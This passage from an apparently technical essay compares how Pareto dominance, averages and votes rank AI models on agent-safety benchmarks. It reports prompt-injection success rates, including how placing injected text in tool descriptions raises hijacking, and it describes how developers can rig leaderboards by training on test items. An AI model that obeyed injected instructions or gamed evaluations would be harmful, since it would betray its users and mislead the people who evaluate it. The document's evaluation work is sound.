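Li and colleagues interpret the scores of 100 as a real weakness. They argue that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are highly capable agents that follow every instruction, including an attacker's. But none of these three models failed any InjecAgent case, even with the enhanced attack prompts, and other AgentDojo results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation.

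Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested thirteen models on AgentDojo's four original suites, including two from the table above. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks delivered through tool output, the usual route in such tests. Its attack success rate was therefore 0%, compared with 100% in Li and colleagues' table. For GPT-OSS-20B, Sakib and colleagues' figures average about 42%. Li and colleagues report 55%, which would become 45% if the column were reversed.

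Older results support the same conclusion. Inspect Evals reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its version of the benchmark. If that conclusion were wrong, the later Claude Opus 4.6 would have to be more than eleven times as easy to hijack as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The Inspect Evals documentation also suggests how a reversal could have happened. Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo through Inspect and calculated the attack success rate as one minus "security". The documentation describes the security score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but in the same line calls it the "targeted attack success rate". If the software records successful attacks, subtracting the score from one gives the share of attacks that failed.

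This isn't proof, because Sakib and colleagues placed the attack in a tool that the attacker controlled, and their main finding is that placement matters a great deal. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time when placed in a tool's output and 74.6% of the time when the same text was in the tool's description. But even attacks in the description succeeded against GPT-5.4 only about 29% of the time on average, far below 100%.

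Li and colleagues support their reading by showing that four of the AgentDojo suites rank the models in much the same order. But reversing every suite would leave that agreement unchanged, so it can't rule out a reversal. A reversed column seems the more likely explanation, and the result files they released should settle the question.

The answer matters because the fronts change almost completely:

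| Front | Table as published | AgentDojo column reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B, Minimax M2.7, Qwen 3.5 35B, Kimi K2.5 | Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-5.1 |
| 3 | none | GPT-OSS-120B, Minimax M2.7, Kimi K2.5 |
| 4 | none | Qwen 3.5 35B |
| 5 | none | Grok 4.20 |

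With the column reversed, one model dominates the other in 31 of the 55 pairs instead of nine, and all ten other models dominate Grok. A buyer who wanted the safest model on these benchmarks would only need to choose between GPT-5.4, which is slightly better on AgentHarm, and Claude Opus 4.6, which is clearly better on ODCV-Bench.

Li and colleagues' main conclusion would change too. W would rise to about 0.45, or 0.56 with the correction for ties. The corrected figure has a p-value of about 0.01, so the benchmarks would show moderate agreement that would rarely arise by chance. The strongest link they found between two benchmarks would also reverse. In their table, models that are easier to hijack on AgentDojo tend to do better on ODCV-Bench, although the link isn't significant after correcting for the six pairs tested. With the column reversed, models that resist hijacking would tend to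 do better.

Either way, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both dominate Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three have the same AgentDojo score, so the comparison depends only on the other benchmarks.

Pareto ranking can't catch a mistake of this kind, because it only compares which of two scores is lower. An easy check is to run a model with a known result before testing the others. Inspect Evals publishes figures for two older models, and a tester who got 91.5% instead of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would notice the error at once.

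### Measuring against an approved model

Now suppose a firm has approved GPT-OSS-20B, which has published scores of 6, 55, 0 and 33. The firm uses it as the reference when considering Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as replacements.

ParetoFuse's distance formula ignores whether a candidate is safer or less safe than the approved model, GPT-OSS-20B, and here it ranks the more dangerous candidate higher. Claude and Gemini are equally far from GPT-OSS-20B on the first three benchmarks. On ODCV-Bench, where GPT-OSS-20B scores 33, Claude's score of 12 is 21 points better and Gemini's score of 45 is 12 points worse. Because Gemini is closer, it dominates Claude by this measure, although Claude is safer on ODCV-Bench and no worse on the other benchmarks.

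The repair is to count a difference only when the candidate is less safe than the reference. The shortfall on evaluation i is

sᵢ = max(0, aᵢ − rᵢ),

where aᵢ is the candidate's score and rᵢ is the reference's.

| Candidate | Distances from GPT-OSS-20B | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0, 45, 0, 21 | 0, 45, 0, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0, 45, 0, 12 | 0, 45, 0, 12 |

Claude now dominates Gemini, as it does on the raw scores. Reversing the AgentDojo column would reduce both shortfalls of 45 to zero, and Claude would still dominate. Using shortfalls can never make a dominated model dominate the other, because a model that scores no higher than another on every evaluation can't have a larger shortfall on any of them.

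But shortfalls don't always give the same order as the raw scores, because a model's shortfall is zero on any benchmark where it is safer than the reference, no matter by how much. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are incomparable on their raw scores. Their shortfalls against GPT-OSS-20B are identical, so Claude's large lead on ODCV-Bench disappears.

Comparing shortfalls can also make incomparable models comparable. In the published table, Grok and Qwen 3.5 Plus both have lower AgentDojo scores than GPT-OSS-20B, so neither has a shortfall there. Grok's ten-point advantage over Qwen 3.5 Plus therefore no longer counts, and Qwen 3.5 Plus dominates Grok. This result depends on which model the firm happened to approve first, although many people would welcome it.

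The choice of approved model also affects whether any candidate can pass. GPT-OSS-20B is on the first front of the published table, and no other model has the same scores, so each of the other ten must fall short of it on at least one benchmark. Qwen 3.5 Plus comes closest, falling short only on ODCV-Bench, by three points. A firm that allowed no shortfall would have to reject all ten. If the AgentDojo column is reversed, GPT-OSS-20B drops to the second front, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 pass on all four benchmarks.

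## What weighted scores and other single rankings do differently

A weighted score can rank one of two incomparable models above the other, but which one ranks higher can depend on details as minor as how a test's results are counted.

### Why dominance needs no common unit

Suppose testers give attackers five attempts instead of one against the four invented models, and count a model as hijacked if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the attack success rate becomes 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The weighted scores below put 80% of the weight on harmful requests and 20% on attacks.

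| Model | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success, five attempts | Weighted score, one attempt | Weighted score, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30% | 83% | 7.6 | 18.2 |
| Birch | 12% | 47% | 10.4 | 17.4 |
| Cedar | 20% | 67% | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| Dogwood | 35% | 88% | 23.0 | 33.7 |

Alder has the better weighted score with one attempt and Birch has the better one with five, even though the models and weights are the same.

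Dominance doesn't change. Birch still beats Cedar on both evaluations, and Alder is still incomparable with each of them. This always holds. Suppose we replace every model's score x on evaluation i with f(x), for any function f that rises whenever x rises. If models A and B originally scored aᵢ and bᵢ, then f(aᵢ) ≤ f(bᵢ) exactly when aᵢ ≤ bᵢ, and likewise for strict inequality. So A dominates B after the change exactly when it did before, and all the fronts stay the same. A firm can therefore compare models on a percentage and a count of flags without deciding how many flags a percentage point is worth. The only requirement is to treat every model alike. If testers gave attackers five attempts against one developer's models and one attempt against another's, the order could change.

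For the same reason, dominance ignores how far apart two models are. In the published table of eleven models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are incomparable, with scores that differ by 2 and 12 points. Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 Plus are also incomparable, although Grok is 70 points worse on AgentHarm and only 10 better on AgentDojo. Most people would want a ranking to treat these two pairs differently.

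### The eleven models by average and by worst score

A plain average does treat them differently. Li and colleagues declined to combine their benchmarks into a single leaderboard, so the averages and worst scores below are new calculations from their figures. As before, lower is safer. The last column shows the average if the AgentDojo results are reversed, as seems likely.

| Model | Average | Worst score | Front | Average, AgentDojo reversed |
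|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 22.5 | 50 | 1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.5 | 55 | 1 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.8 | 50 | 2 | 24.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5 | 100 | 1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 100 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 32.0 | 76 | 2 | 19.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.5 | 97 | 1 | 10.0 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 34.0 | 89 | 2 | 14.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.8 | 97 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8 | 100 | 2 | 12.8 |
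| Grok 4.20 | 45.8 | 74 | 1 | 50.8 |

The average ranks Grok last, which matches common sense better than its place on the first front. GPT-OSS-120B comes third, ahead of four first-front models, even though Qwen 3.5 Plus dominates it. Qwen 3.5 Plus still ranks above GPT-OSS-120B, as it would with any positive weights, but a dominated model can rank above non-dominated models that don't dominate it. A firm that can't use Qwen 3.5 Plus might find GPT-OSS-120B an attractive substitute, which you couldn't tell from its front number.

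Equal weights don't give the benchmarks equal influence. AgentDojo scores range over 60 points. Without Grok, AgentHarm scores range over only 16 and ODCV-Bench scores over 33, so AgentDojo has the most influence on the order of the other ten models. An error in the AgentDojo column therefore also distorts the ranking most. Reversing that column moves the top three models by average to ninth, eighth and tenth place.

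Ranking by worst score is more cautious because it treats a model as only as safe as its worst result. It needs no weights, but it still needs a common unit, because it compares scores from different benchmarks, such as a 74 on AgentHarm and a 76 on AgentDojo. Under this rule, Grok moves from last place to fourth. The other ten models all have their worst score on AgentDojo, so the other three benchmarks have almost no effect on the ranking. The rule also ties GPT-OSS-120B with Qwen 3.5 Plus, even though Qwen dominates it. Breaking ties by the second-worst score would put Qwen ahead, with a 36 to GPT-OSS-120B's 39.

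### Models that no weights can put first

If all the weights are positive, the model with the best weighted score is on the Pareto front. But some models on the front, including GLM-5.1, can't come first under any positive weights.

Imagine that a firm sends each task at random to one of two models, 6% to Qwen 3.5 Plus and 94% to Claude Opus 4.6. The expected scores of this mixture are the corresponding averages:

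| | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% Qwen 3.5 Plus, 94% Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 97 | 0 | 13.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 97 | 0 | 25 |

The mixture is at least as good as GLM-5.1 on everything, so its weighted score is lower under any positive weights. That score is an average of Qwen's and Claude's weighted scores, so at least one of the two must also score lower than GLM-5.1. The weights determine which one. Neither model dominates GLM-5.1, because Qwen is worse on ODCV-Bench and Claude is worse on AgentDojo.

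Each of the other five models on the first front can rank first under some weighting. Grok ranks first if AgentDojo carries more than about 77% of the weight and the other benchmarks share the rest equally. GPT-OSS-20B ranks first only if ODCV-Bench has about twice the weight of AgentDojo, and AgentHarm has less weight than either.

Leaving out GLM-5.1 would matter to few firms, since it scores 13 points worse than Claude on ODCV-Bench and only three points better on AgentDojo. But a weighted score can also leave out a model that a firm wants. A fifth invented model, Elm, carries out 7% of harmful requests and has an attack success rate of 22%. Elm beats Birch only if harmful requests get a weight of more than 77%, and beats Alder only if they get less than 62%, so no weighting ranks it first. If the firm can accept at most 8% on harmful requests and 25% on attacks, Alder fails the second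 limit, Birch fails the first, and Elm is the only one of the five models that passes both.

The trouble comes from adding the scores, not from using a single number. If the firm divides each score by its limit and ranks models by the larger of the two results, Elm gets 0.88, Alder 1.20 and Birch 1.25. More generally, Hsiao and colleagues point out in their work on detecting unusual items that every item on the front is best under some combination of the criteria, though not necessarily a weighted sum.

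They also prove how much of the front weighted sums miss in a large collection. Suppose n items have scores between 0 and 1 on d criteria. As n grows, the expected number of front items that no non-negative weights can put first, as a share of the expected size of the front, is at least

(d − 1) / (4d − 2)

and at most 1 − d!/dᵈ. With two criteria the share lies between 17% and 50%, and with four it lies between 21% and 91%. In a simulation with two criteria, the number of missed items grew at a rate that implies a share of about 31%. In further simulations with two to seven criteria, the share rose with the number of criteria.

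The theorem, which Hsiao and colleagues call the Scalarization Gap Theorem, assumes that the items are independent draws from the same distribution. The criteria may be correlated, but every combination of scores must be possible, including near-perfect scores on all of them at once. The theorem is about large collections, so eleven AI models are far too few, and models from the same developer are hardly independent. It gives a reason to expect missed models but doesn't establish how many a particular comparison will have.

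### Does missing part of the front matter in practice?

An earlier version of this work, *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (Hsiao, Xu and colleagues, 2012), described its method as "provably better than linear combinations of the criteria". The later theorem shows only that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front. The experiments in the 2015 version gave mixed results on whether this makes a detector less accurate.

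Hsiao and colleagues compared their method with five standard detectors that used weighted sums. They measured accuracy as the chance that a detector rates a random unusual item as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The simulated data had six criteria, and they tried 600 random sets of weights. The real data were the paths of pedestrians filmed in an open area, and a human viewer had labelled the unusual ones. For these paths, they used two criteria, speed and shape, with 100 sets of weights.

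| Method | Simulated data | Pedestrian paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto depth (no weights) | 0.885 | 0.944 |
| Best detector with its best weights | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Same detector with its median weights | 0.757 | 0.754 |

On the pedestrian paths, one detector with its best weights beat the Pareto method. But nobody could have picked those weights without the labels, and the detector's median result was far worse. In the simulations, the Pareto method beat the best weights only when there were more than four criteria.

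The larger gain came from avoiding bad weights. Someone ranking AI models has no labelled answers to check the weights against, so the median row is the better guide to how much an arbitrary choice of weights might worsen the ranking.

### Letting the evaluations vote

A firm could avoid both weights and units by comparing models in pairs and counting the benchmarks on which each is safer. The model that is safer on more benchmarks beats the other. This works quite well on the published figures for the eleven models. No model beats GPT-5.4 or Qwen 3.5 Plus, and every other model beats Grok.

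Voting doesn't always work so neatly. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat measures as voters and models as candidates. Their main data come from HELM, a framework that records several measures for each language model, applied to MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. In formal logic, three measures rank three models as follows:

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of output |
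|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two measures to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 by two to one, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 by two to one. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That figure makes cycles sound more common than they are, because it includes every subject for which any three of the six measures produced a cycle among any three models. In a broader test of 198,702 combinations of subject, models and measures, the majority vote gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. With nine models and four measures, however, that rate fell to 58%.

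Averaging each model's places across the measures always avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all fifteen models already on the list. GPT-3.5 then ranked above Claude, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5 and so moved only Claude down a place on speed. Adding one model reversed the order of some existing pair in 44 of the 57 subjects.

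In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this sort. Suppose there are at least three models and two measures, and a rule has to turn any possible set of rankings into one complete and consistent ranking. Such a rule can't meet all of these conditions:

- If every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each measure ranks those two.
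- No single measure always decides the result.

Majority voting can fail to give a consistent ranking, and averaging models' places in the rankings breaks the second condition. The theorem does not cover a weighted sum of the raw scores, because the sum uses the sizes of the differences as well as the rankings. Adding Llama 2 could not reverse the order of two other models' weighted totals. However, a weighted sum requires a common unit for the scores, and Alder and Birch changed places when that unit changed.

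Dominance meets all three conditions and never produces a cycle. The theorem doesn't rule this out because dominance doesn't have to rank every pair. In the published table, it leaves 46 of the 55 pairs unranked.

Sorting models by front number breaks the second condition, as averaging places does, because removing Birch would move Cedar up to Alder's front.

### When voting does work

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real measures often produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns in the rankings that each guarantee a consistent majority ranking, though two of them do so only when the number of measures is odd.

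- **Single-peaked:** the models can stand in a line so that each measure has one favourite and likes models less the farther they are from it in either direction. Small models might be at one end and large ones at the other.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that each measure puts one group entirely above the other. Different measures may favour different groups.
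- **Near-consensus:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 46.5% of them at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. The patterns were most common when the measures were nearly the same. Individual subjects were single-peaked 99.98% of the time with three versions of accuracy, compared with 40% with one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures.

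The second figure is more relevant to safety evaluations that conflict, although Gordienko and colleagues didn't test any. A majority vote can also rank models consistently without these patterns. In another collection, OpenML, only four of 80 datasets fitted a pattern, but the majority vote gave a consistent ranking on 40. On 21 more, one model beat all the others even though the rest of the ranking was inconsistent. A firm that needs only one model could use such a result, but it would be treating every evaluation as equally important and every win as equally large. A one-point lead on ODCV-Bench would therefore cancel a 70-point deficit on AgentHarm.

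### The case for a single score

The crudest single ranking uses one benchmark and ignores the rest, which can be badly misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 8B had the best result on AgentHarm but the second-worst on InjecAgent. An average would at least take both results into account.

The best argument for averages comes from aiXamine, a testing platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine scores, including resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, and willingness to answer harmless requests. All nine use the same scale, where higher is better, and the overall score is their plain average. GPT-5 leads with 81.8, followed by Gemini 3 with 80.6.

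Pareto ranking would barely separate the models at the top of this leaderboard. In the published scores, Qwen3.5-4B is the only dominated model among the twenty with the highest averages. Both Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Qwen3.5-9B dominate it. No model outside the top twenty can dominate one inside it, because a dominating model always has a higher average. So 19 of the top twenty are on the first front of all 121 models. The twenty models' averages, by contrast, span 8.4 points.

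Deniz and colleagues also tested how much the order depends on the weights. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and compared each resulting ranking with the equal-weight one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ was 0.775, which means about 11% of model pairs switched order. They conclude that changing the weights rarely moves a model between broad tiers but often changes the order within a tier. A firm that only wants to separate strong models from weak ones could therefore use the average score without choosing the weights very carefully.

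The weights matter more when the firm has to choose among the strongest models. Deniz and colleagues wrote six sets of weights for different users. The healthcare set, for example, emphasizes privacy and factual accuracy, while the set for coding assistants emphasizes secure code. Among the top fifteen models, the winner changed in four of the six cases, and an average of 27% of model pairs switched order between two sets of weights. GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places.

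An average can also hide a large drop in one score. GPT-5 scores 3.8 points higher overall than its predecessor, GPT-4o, but 21.7 points lower on privacy. A hospital that cares most about privacy could upgrade because of the overall score and end up with a model that is much worse at protecting it. Reporting the nine scores beside the average would reveal the problem, and a firm with some idea of its priorities could choose to specify the weights only partly.

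### How easily developers can rig a ranking

A single score also gives developers a single target. Wang and colleagues found an extreme case in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines two rates: how many of the unsafe records the model catches, and how many of its "unsafe" labels are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is

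F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

A program that labels every record unsafe would beat five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested on the benchmark's single score, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. If the benchmark reported missed dangers and false alarms separately, the program would have a 0% miss rate and a 100% false alarm rate. It then wouldn't dominate any model that recognized at least one safe record. It could still be on the Pareto front, though, because only a model that misses no dangers could dominate it.

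Developers can also train a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first. It assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and leaves other scores unchanged, which favours the cheating developer. The table shows the share of tasks needed to put the median model first on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks.

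| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

The mean win rate is the share of models that a given model matches or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. It is the hardest to rig because a huge gain on one task counts only to the extent that the model overtakes others, whereas an average counts the whole gain. But like the averaged places that Llama 2 upset, the win rate depends on which other models are on the list, so adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Partly for that reason, HELM switched from win rates to average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

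Pareto ranking has a weakness that follows from its definition, though Gordienko and colleagues don't consider this method. A developer can put a model on the first front by training on a single evaluation, if the model then gets the best score on it, with no ties. The model can score terribly on everything else, as Grok nearly does in the published table. Dominance over a particular rival is much harder to fake, because the developer has to remove every evaluation on which its model is worse. Claiming that a new model dominates a named competitor is therefore stronger evidence than claiming that it is on the Pareto front.

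## How the choice of evaluations shapes the front

A model can reach the Pareto front by scoring best on a single evaluation, so the choice of evaluations helps determine which models are on it. The front also tends to grow as evaluations are added, even irrelevant ones.

### How many models reach the front by chance

Suppose n models each have d scores, the scores are unrelated to one another, and there are no ties. Let M(n, d) be the average number of models on the front. With one score, only the best model is on the front, so M(n, 1) = 1. With more scores,

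M(n, d) = M(n − 1, d) + M(n, d − 1)/n, where M(0, d) = 0.

To see why, take the model with the worst last score. It can't dominate any other model, so it doesn't affect which of the others are non-dominated, and on average M(n − 1, d) of them are. That model is on the front only if no other model dominates it on the remaining d − 1 scores, since all the others beat it on the last one. Its last score is independent of its other scores, so its chance of being on the front is the same as any model's chance of being non-dominated on those d − 1 scores, M(n, d − 1)/n.

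For two models and two scores, the formula gives an average of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 models on the front. Half the time, one model wins on both scores and is alone on the front. Otherwise, each model wins on one score and both are on the front. The table gives the averages for 11 models, the number in the worked ranking, and for 121, the number on the aiXamine leaderboard.

| Unrelated scores | Front, 11 models | Front, 121 models |
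|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 30.7 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 49.4 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 68.2 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 84.7 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 97.4 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 106.5 |

The scores that Li and colleagues published put six of eleven models on the first front. They used four benchmarks, but ten of the models tie on InjecAgent, so the row for three scores is the fairer comparison. In that row, unrelated scores put an average of 5.3 models on the front, which is close to the published six. Reversing the AgentDojo column leaves only two models on the front, which fits the moderate agreement between the benchmarks after the reversal.

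If aiXamine's nine scores were unrelated, about 106 of its 121 models would be on the Pareto front, and the ranking would rule out only about 15.

Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaussian to stable and back*, give a quick way to see how rare dominance becomes. The chance that one random model is at least as good as another on all d unrelated scores is 1 in 2ᵈ, as if each score were a coin toss. With nine scores this is 1 in 512. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would show dominance. On aiXamine, 19 of the twenty models with the highest averages are on the front, which is therefore little evidence that each has a distinctive strength. (Models picked for their similar averages are also less likely than random ones to dominate each other.)

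Dominance also almost disappears beyond a certain number of scores. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that for a large number of models n, this threshold is about 2 × log₂ n, so doubling the number of models raises it by only two scores. The threshold is about seven scores for eleven models and about fourteen for 121. The theorem applies in the limit of large n, but the table shows that it is a fair guide even for eleven models, since with seven unrelated scores fewer than one of them is dominated on average.

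Another formula for large collections is much less reliable for a handful of models. *Maxima in hypercubes* (Bai, Devroye and Hwang, 2005) approximates the average size of the front as (ln n)ᵈ⁻¹/(d − 1)! for n models and d scores. Several groups derived this result independently, including Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978) in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*. For eleven models and four scores, the formula gives 2.3, while the recurrence gives 7.3, so the recurrence is the better choice for small collections.

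### What correlation between scores does

Real safety scores are usually related to one another. If every evaluation ranked the models in the same order, the top-ranked model would dominate all the others, and the front would have one member however many evaluations there were. A near-copy of an existing evaluation therefore adds far fewer models to the front than an unrelated evaluation does.

Conflicting scores tend to put more models on the front. Suppose every model's scores add up to the same total. A model that does better than another on one score must then do worse on another score, so no model dominates any other and all of them are on the front. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* uses such data as an extreme test for its algorithm.

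The length of a front can be a rough check on how far the evaluations agree. A front much shorter than the expected length in the table suggests that the scores tend to rise and fall together, and a much longer one suggests trade-offs. But the length doesn't show why the scores are related.

### Adding or splitting an evaluation

Adding an evaluation almost never removes a model from the front. This happens only when another model has the same scores on all the existing evaluations and a better score on the new one. Any model with different scores is worse than the front model on at least one existing evaluation, so it still cannot dominate the front model after the addition.

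In the published table of eleven models, the front on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench alone consists of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Adding AgentDojo as published brings in Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-5.1 and Grok 4.20. Four of the six models on the published front are therefore there only because of the AgentDojo column, which is probably reversed. If it is, adding AgentDojo with the scores corrected brings in no other models.

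Splitting an evaluation into parts works much the same way. Suppose the testers of the four invented models made half their attacks by email and half through web pages, and now report a separate score for each.

| Model | Harmful requests carried out | Email attacks | Web page attacks | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2% | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Birch | 10% | 14% | 10% | 12% |
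| Cedar | 15% | 6% | 34% | 20% |
| Dogwood | 20% | 40% | 30% | 35% |

Birch dominates Cedar when attack success is a single combined rate. Splitting that rate adds Cedar to the front alongside Alder and Birch, without any new tests or changes to the models, because Cedar resists email attacks better than Birch does.

Splitting an averaged evaluation into its parts can't remove a model from the front. If one model is at least as good as another on every part and better on one, it also has the better average, so it already dominated the other model before the split. Merging parts into an average can therefore only shrink the front or leave it unchanged. A weighted score is the extreme case, in which all the evaluations are merged into one number.

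Choosing evaluations therefore partly replaces choosing weights. Leaving out an evaluation is like giving it a weight of zero, and if it is included, even a small advantage on it can keep a model from being dominated. Two testers choosing from the same benchmarks can reach opposite results. GPT-5.4 dominates Grok on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but Grok is ahead if only the published AgentDojo scores are used.

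A developer whose model just misses the front can exploit this by looking for one more evaluation. The model only has to outscore the models that dominate it on the new evaluation. If there are k of them and the new scores are unrelated to the old, its chance of reaching the front is 1 in k + 1. In the published table, only Qwen 3.5 Plus dominates GPT-OSS-120B, so an evaluation that assigned random scores would move GPT-OSS-120B onto the front half the time. A buyer can guard against this by choosing the evaluations, and how finely to divide them, before seeing any results.

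### Best on one score and bad at the rest

A model needs only the sole best score on one evaluation to be on the front, as happened with Grok 4.20. A badly designed score can therefore put a useless model there.

Wang and colleagues audited up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 18 completed the R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm benchmarks. Seven of the 18 are on the front, by a new calculation from the published figures, which the table converts so that lower is safer. If the three scores were unrelated, an average of 6.9 of 18 models would be on the front.

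| Model on the front | Harmless records called unsafe (R-Judge) | Attack success rate (InjecAgent) | Harmful task score (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 68% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 23% | 19% |
| o3-mini | 3% | 13% | 23% |
| Nova Lite | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 10% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21% | 6% | 58% |

Llama 3.1 8B is on the front because it has the best AgentHarm score, although it labels nearly every harmless record unsafe and usually follows attackers' instructions. By contrast, o3-mini does well on all three evaluations and dominates nine of the eleven models off the front.

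The first column is based on R-Judge's specificity, the share of harmless records of agents' behaviour that the model correctly labels as harmless. A model that labels every record as harmless would miss every danger but score 1, ahead of o3-mini's 0.97. It would be on the front even if it also obeyed every attacker and carried out every harmful task.

R-Judge's usual score, F1, has the opposite weakness, since a judge that calls everything unsafe scores 0.690. Even o3-mini, which has the highest specificity of the 21 models with valid results, scores only 0.702.

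A judge that gives every record the same label, whether unsafe or harmless, stays on the front when missed dangers and false alarms are reported separately, so merging the two rates is better here. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records that a model labels correctly. Either constant judge scores 0.5 on this measure, lower than all 18 models, so its R-Judge performance could not put it on the front.

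Replacing specificity with balanced accuracy also adds two real models, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3, to the seven already on the front. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest balanced accuracy of the 18 models, at 0.85, which specificity alone did not show.

The InjecAgent score involves a similar choice. Wang and colleagues calculated it only from outputs the benchmark could score, which for Llama 3.1 8B meant 116 of 300. If every unusable output counted as a successful attack, the front would shrink from seven models to four, because o3-mini would dominate Nova Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano.

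### A trade-off that disappeared

Incomparable models can make it look as if one kind of safety comes at the expense of another. Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off among their first seven models. Those that were better at not flagging harmless records on R-Judge tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm. The rank correlation was −0.64, where 1 means that both scores put the models in the same order and −1 means opposite orders.

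With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. So a strong apparent trade-off or agreement is common in groups this small, even when there is no overall pattern.

The result for 18 models isn't very stable either. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39. The worked ranking has even fewer models, only eleven, so it can't establish whether two kinds of safety conflict in general.

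The individual comparisons are still meaningful. Llama 3.1 8B scored better than o3-mini on AgentHarm and worse on R-Judge, and a firm choosing between them has to take that into account. But a developer shouldn't conclude that improving a model on one benchmark would make it worse on the other.

The benchmarks rank the models differently mainly because they test different things. R-Judge tests how a model assesses someone else's actions, while the other two test what the model does itself. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from having too few test questions, since the rankings hardly changed when Wang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the items within each benchmark.

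### When a safety score partly measures capability

Safety scores can also agree or conflict because they depend on how capable a model is. Wang and colleagues compared their safety scores with scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

| R-Judge measure | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
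| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Models with more knowledge are better at spotting danger in the records, but hardly better at recognizing harmless records. Ranking models by F1 therefore partly ranks them by knowledge. Ranking by specificity largely avoids this, but it gives a perfect score to a model that labels every record harmless.

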